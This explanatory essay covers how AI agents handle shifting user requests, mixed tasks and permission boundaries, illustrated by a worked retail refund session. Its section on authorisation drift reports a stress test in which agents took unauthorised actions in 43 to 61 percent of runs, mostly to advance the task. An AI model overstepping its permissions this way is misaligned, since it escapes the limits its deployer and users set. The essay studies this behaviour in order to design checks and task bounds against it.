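Gradual shifts are the hardest to catch. For example, a customer might ask whether an order includes a light bulb, then how bright the bulb is, then whether a brighter one would fit, and finally whether the lamp would be safe near a bath. The conversation starts with an order question and ends with a request for product advice, but people could disagree about which message changed the task. A checker should compare each message with the written definition of an order question, because comparing it with the previous message would show only small changes.

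A user can change a request without changing the task. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of change. Someone looking for a restaurant in New York might add that they are vegan (revealing a detail), move the search to Brooklyn (revising a detail), or ask the agent to book a table (switching task). Only the booking changes the task class, but a revision can still take a request outside the task bound, for example by raising a refund from 80 euros to 120.

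### How often sessions contain several tasks

The broadest estimate comes from *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, January 2026), which covers about a million Claude.ai conversations from one week in November 2025. Claude judged that users handled multiple tasks in 9 percent of these conversations. The share was 8 percent for software development and 10 percent for personal life management.

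These figures count tasks, not task classes. Two questions about two parcels are two tasks but involve no transition between classes. The manager's courier assignment might count as one task, although it needs three classes. The share of conversations with a transition could therefore be higher or lower than 9 percent. The API sample can't provide a better figure because its records aren't linked into sessions.

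The measure also describes chat, and agents work differently. Anthropic (2026) notes in its June report that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use Claude. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds, but the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. A user who sends only one prompt cannot change the goal during the session, so any transitions come from the assignment or the agent.

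Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives some idea of how much room agents have for side steps. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four prompts, each followed by around ten actions. Users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but Claude made about 80 percent of the decisions about how to do it, such as which commands to run, and most side steps come from these decisions about how.

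"Coding" agents also do work other than coding. In 56 percent of sessions, the main activity was writing, fixing or testing code, or orchestrating other agents. In 17 percent it was operating software, in 14 percent planning or exploring, and in 13 percent analysing data or writing prose. Each session has only one label, so these figures don't show how many sessions mixed activities. To find that out, a deployer has to count the transitions between activities in its own logs.

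### What changing a request does to the answer

A customer who asks for a refund on one lamp, then on both, then on only one leaves outdated requests in the conversation. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, measured how much such requests hurt performance. They took 125 problems from fields such as coding, maths and database queries, and turned each into a conversation in which a simulated user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements. They included a withdrawn requirement only if obeying it would change the grade. The user always ends up wanting what the original problem asked for, so the original grader can score the answer.

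The table shows the average scores of one model, Qwen3.5-122B, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Conversation | Score |
|---|---|
| The final request in a single message | 0.778 |
| Equally long conversation, but the request never changes | 0.734 |
| The request changes along the way | 0.469 |

The middle row is a control. The user states the whole request at the start, then repeatedly confirms that nothing has changed. This conversation has as many turns as the changing conversation and about as much text from the user.

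Without this control, poor performance in long conversations might explain the whole fall from 0.778 to 0.469. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* describes earlier research in which performance fell by about 30 percent when users spread a request over several messages without changing it. In Zhang and colleagues' test, length alone accounted for 0.044 of the fall. The other 0.265, or 86 percent, appeared only when the request changed.

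The control doesn't completely isolate the effect of the changes, because it also puts the whole request in the first message. The results also varied by subject. On the 21 maths problems, the control and the changing conversations both scored 0.667. The control covered only one model, but all eight models tested did worse when requests changed. Claude Opus 4.7 completely solved 59 percent of the problems when it got the final request directly, but only 18 percent in the hardest conversations.

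Tack and colleagues' test conversations include changes of task as well as changes of detail. Each conversation has six changes, two of each of three kinds. GPT 5.5's accuracy fell from 99.0 to 80.5 percent on maths problems and from 86 to 80 percent on software repairs. The software result is less certain because the drop amounts to only three of 50 problems. Three other models scored zero on the repairs, but Tack and colleagues found that several agents had used up their allowance of tool calls, so those zeros partly reflect the test's limits.

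#### Keeping track of the current request

Zhang and colleagues also tested a repair called StateForge. After each message, a second model updates a list of the user's current requirements. It deletes anything the user has replaced or withdrawn, along with any conclusions that depended on it. The agent sees the updated list just before the latest message. Finally, StateForge checks the format of the agent's answer.

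In a separate comparison on the same problems, StateForge raised the score from 0.367 to 0.467. Giving the agent a perfectly accurate list raised it to 0.549, well below the 0.778 for a single message. Outdated requests therefore seem to lower the score even when the agent has the right list, perhaps because the old conversation is still there. Two tools that only shortened the history scored 0.354 and 0.392. A summary can keep both the old and new requests without making clear which is current.

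A deployer may not need StateForge itself. When the researchers reran the test with simple recaps that used as much computing as StateForge, they found no clear difference between the two.

Restating the request also helped when agents used live tools. Over 100 tasks, the agent scored 0.697 when it got the final request directly, 0.594 when the request changed, and 0.720 when the request changed but the simulated user restated the final version at the end. The gain from restating was only in partial credit, and the share of tasks done completely right stayed at 19 percent. Still, restating a request is easy. The shop's software can show the customer the current request, such as "refund one lamp, 40 euros", and wait for the customer to confirm it before any money moves, in case the agent's own summary is wrong.

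### Returning to unfinished work

Mixing tasks can cause errors even when every task belongs to the same class. In *Switch-SWE*, Chang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave seven coding agents 200 software tasks, each divided into stages. The agents did every task twice, once without interruption and once with stages of four other unfinished tasks in between. Each task had its own copy of the code, so the tasks shared only the conversation.

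Interruptions lowered agents' task completion rates by 6 to 15 percentage points, with an average of 11.5. Agents mixed up the requirements of different tasks and lost track of what they had already done. In one agent framework, added software gave the agent only the history relevant to the current task and a short summary of its progress. This raised the completion rate for interrupted tasks by 5.5 to 15.5 points, depending on the model.

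The researchers chose the tasks partly by how earlier runs had gone, so the average loss may differ for ordinary work. *Multimodal Task Interference* (2026) describes a similar effect, in which conversation history from a different task lowers a model's performance on the next one. Such errors can occur even when a session contains only permitted tasks, so a task bound can't prevent them, but keeping a separate history for each task can.

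### Agents that exceed their authorisation

Agents can also go beyond their permissions without any new request from the user. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 648 invented assignments. Each assignment was designed to have a permitted way to finish and a tempting but unnecessary action that the agent had no authority to take. Nobody tried to trick the agents. The models that completed at least nine in ten assignments exceeded their permissions in 43 to 61 percent of runs.

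These rates come from a stress test. The researchers designed the assignments to tempt agents to overstep and revised those that didn't, so the rates don't measure how often agents overstep in ordinary use. The oversteps were mostly avoidable, since 86 percent of the assignments had at least one run that succeeded without overstepping. But when a person checked 20 assignments, only 14 had a permitted route that met all the researchers' requirements.

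Most first oversteps seemed to serve the task. Three language models judged 600 runs in which an agent had overstepped, and by majority vote they labeled 97.4 percent of the first oversteps as helping with the assignment. The judges agreed 92.4 percent of the time, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Nearly every label was the same, so judges picking labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 92.0 percent of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.045, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The judges therefore hardly agreed on which oversteps were the exceptions, and no human checked their labels.

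If the finding is even roughly right, a checker that tests whether an action helps the user will approve most oversteps. It should instead test whether the task bound permits the action. Agents gathered more data than allowed mostly in the early and middle parts of a run, and went beyond the requested task mostly in the second half. This timing suggests that a deployer could limit data access at the start and check near the end whether the agent has already finished what the user asked for.

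### Rules for moving between classes

A deployer can choose among five rules, or combine them. The table applies each rule to the manager's courier assignment.

| Rule | What happens |
|---|---|
| Allow only listed combinations | The agent starts only if the company has approved web research, budget changes and outside email together |
| Apply the strictest class's limits throughout | If outside email needs approval, so does every web search |
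| Re-authorise at each transition | The manager approves the move to the budget, then the move to email |
| Start a new session | The email session begins with only the chosen courier's name and price |
| Hand over to another agent | An agent with only an email tool writes to the courier |

**Listed combinations** suit compound tasks because the deployer can decide which ones to allow before work starts. With 12 classes, there are 12 × 11 = 132 ordered transitions between two classes. Order matters because an agent can put private records in an email only if it reads them before writing the email. Testing each transition 50 times would take 6,600 tests, and there are 1,320 possible routes through three different classes. It is much easier to approve the few combinations that people need and refuse the rest.

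Applying the strictest class's limits to a whole session is simple if the deployer knows all the classes in advance. Otherwise, the limits have to tighten when a stricter class first appears and stay tight until the session ends. This rule works well for classes with similar controls. Where controls differ widely, it slows harmless work, and people who have to approve every web search will soon stop reading the requests.

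Re-authorisation puts approval at the point where the risk changes, which is also a natural time to restate the request. The person who approves must have the right to do so. For example, a customer can confirm an address but can't authorise tax advice that the shop has excluded. Permission should end with the task, so that an agent returning to an earlier task doesn't keep the later task's tools.

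Starting a new session removes outdated requests and keeps the histories of different tasks apart. Users may then have to repeat themselves, so the deployer should carry over the few facts the next task needs. Limits on money, such as a cap on total refunds, also have to apply across sessions, because otherwise each new session would reset the total.

Handing a task to another agent brings in a separate set of tools, but passing on the whole conversation can undo part of the benefit. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) explains that when one model replaces another during a long task, the inherited history gives the new model the information it needs, but also examples of how the old model behaved. It is safer to pass on a short record of the request and any changes already made.

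Dividing the work can also make agents less useful. Cao and colleagues tested separate planning and execution stages on four models. Oversteps became less common for three models and more common for the fourth. In one model, they fell from 61 to 8 percent of runs, but the success rate among runs without an overstep also fell, from 94 to 23 percent. The set-up didn't divide work by task class, so a handover between specialised agents might do better. Still, deployers should measure completed work as well as violations.

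#### Success across several stages

Combining imperfect stages remains risky under any rule for transitions. If an assignment has four independent stages and the agent succeeds at each one 95 percent of the time, it completes about 81 percent of assignments (0.95⁴). To complete 95 percent, it would need a success rate of about 98.7 percent at each stage.

Real stages may not be independent. Overall success could be as high as 95 percent if the same difficult assignments fail at every stage, but it would be 80 percent if every failure falls on a different assignment. Both figures assume that the agent does each stage as well in the combined session as it did in separate tests, which Chang and colleagues' results make doubtful. A deployer that permits a compound task should therefore test the agent on some complete assignments.

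### Recovering from a wrong transition

Sometimes a deployer discovers a forbidden transition only after the agent has made it. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for this case. Once a detector raises an alarm, a small model works backwards through the agent's steps until it finds several in a row that fit the original task. It also lists what the agent changed outside the conversation.

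If the agent has only read things when it makes a mistake, the system returns the conversation to the point before the mistake and lets the agent continue. If something the agent read caused the mistake, such as a misleading web page, the system also warns the agent, because otherwise it could read the page again and repeat the mistake. If the agent has changed anything, the system passes the case to a person, because deleting messages from the conversation does not cancel a refund or restore a file.

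A shop that separates reading from changing should count a customer service agent's reply as a change. An agent that looks up the wrong order has only read a record, but once it tells the customer what the record contains, nobody can undo that.

### One retail-agent session

The shop's task bound permits five tasks, which gives 20 ordered transitions. It can rule out some of them by looking at what each task requires. Address changes are possible only before an order leaves the warehouse, and refunds only afterwards, so an agent can't move between an address change and a refund on the same undivided order in one short session. That excludes 8 of the 20 transitions. The shop then writes three rules for the remaining 12:

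- The agent may move freely between order questions and address changes, with each address change keeping its own controls.
- Every refund starts in a new session through the refund form.
- If a customer changes a claim from "never arrived" to "arrived broken", or the reverse, the case goes to the staff.

Anything outside the five tasks remains out of class, whatever came before it.

In this invented session, a customer who has bought two lamps for 40 euros each asks where they are. The agent looks up the order and replies that the courier delivered it on Tuesday. The customer then writes that one lamp arrived broken and asks for the money back. The customer's goal has changed, and the ordinary chat has no refund tool, so the agent offers the button that opens the form.

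The new session receives the order number and the name of the damaged item, but not the earlier chat. It starts under the same conditions as the shop's 250 refund tests, so their results still apply. If the agent handled refunds in the middle of a chat, the shop would need new tests.

Before the agent issues the refund, the customer notices that the second lamp is cracked too. The task class stays the same, but the amount doubles. The software replaces the old request with the new one, shows the customer "refund two lamps, 80 euros, to the original card", and waits for confirmation. It then checks that the amount is within the 100-euro limit and that neither lamp has already been refunded. The agent issues the refund, and the refund session closes.

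When the ordinary chat resumes, the agent receives a one-line record of the refund so that it won't treat the claim as unfinished. The customer then asks how much of the 80 euros was value added tax. This resembles the order questions the agent may answer, but those cover only an order's contents, status and expected delivery date, so the agent tells the customer where to download the invoice, which shows the figure. If many customers ask this, the shop can test the task and add it to the bound.

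The customer then explains that the lamps were for a business and asks whether to correct last quarter's tax return, which is a request for tax advice. The agent can answer without a tool, so the shop has to rely on the detector. The detector could miss the change if it compares the request only with the previous message, because both are about tax on the same refund. Comparing the request with the list of permitted tasks would show clearly that it doesn't fit.

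The agent says that the shop can't advise on tax returns and suggests an accountant or the tax office. Asking the customer to confirm the request wouldn't help, because the request is already clear and the customer can't extend the agent's permissions. Handing the customer over to the shop's staff would be little better, since they aren't tax advisers either. The refund was within the bound and stays in place.
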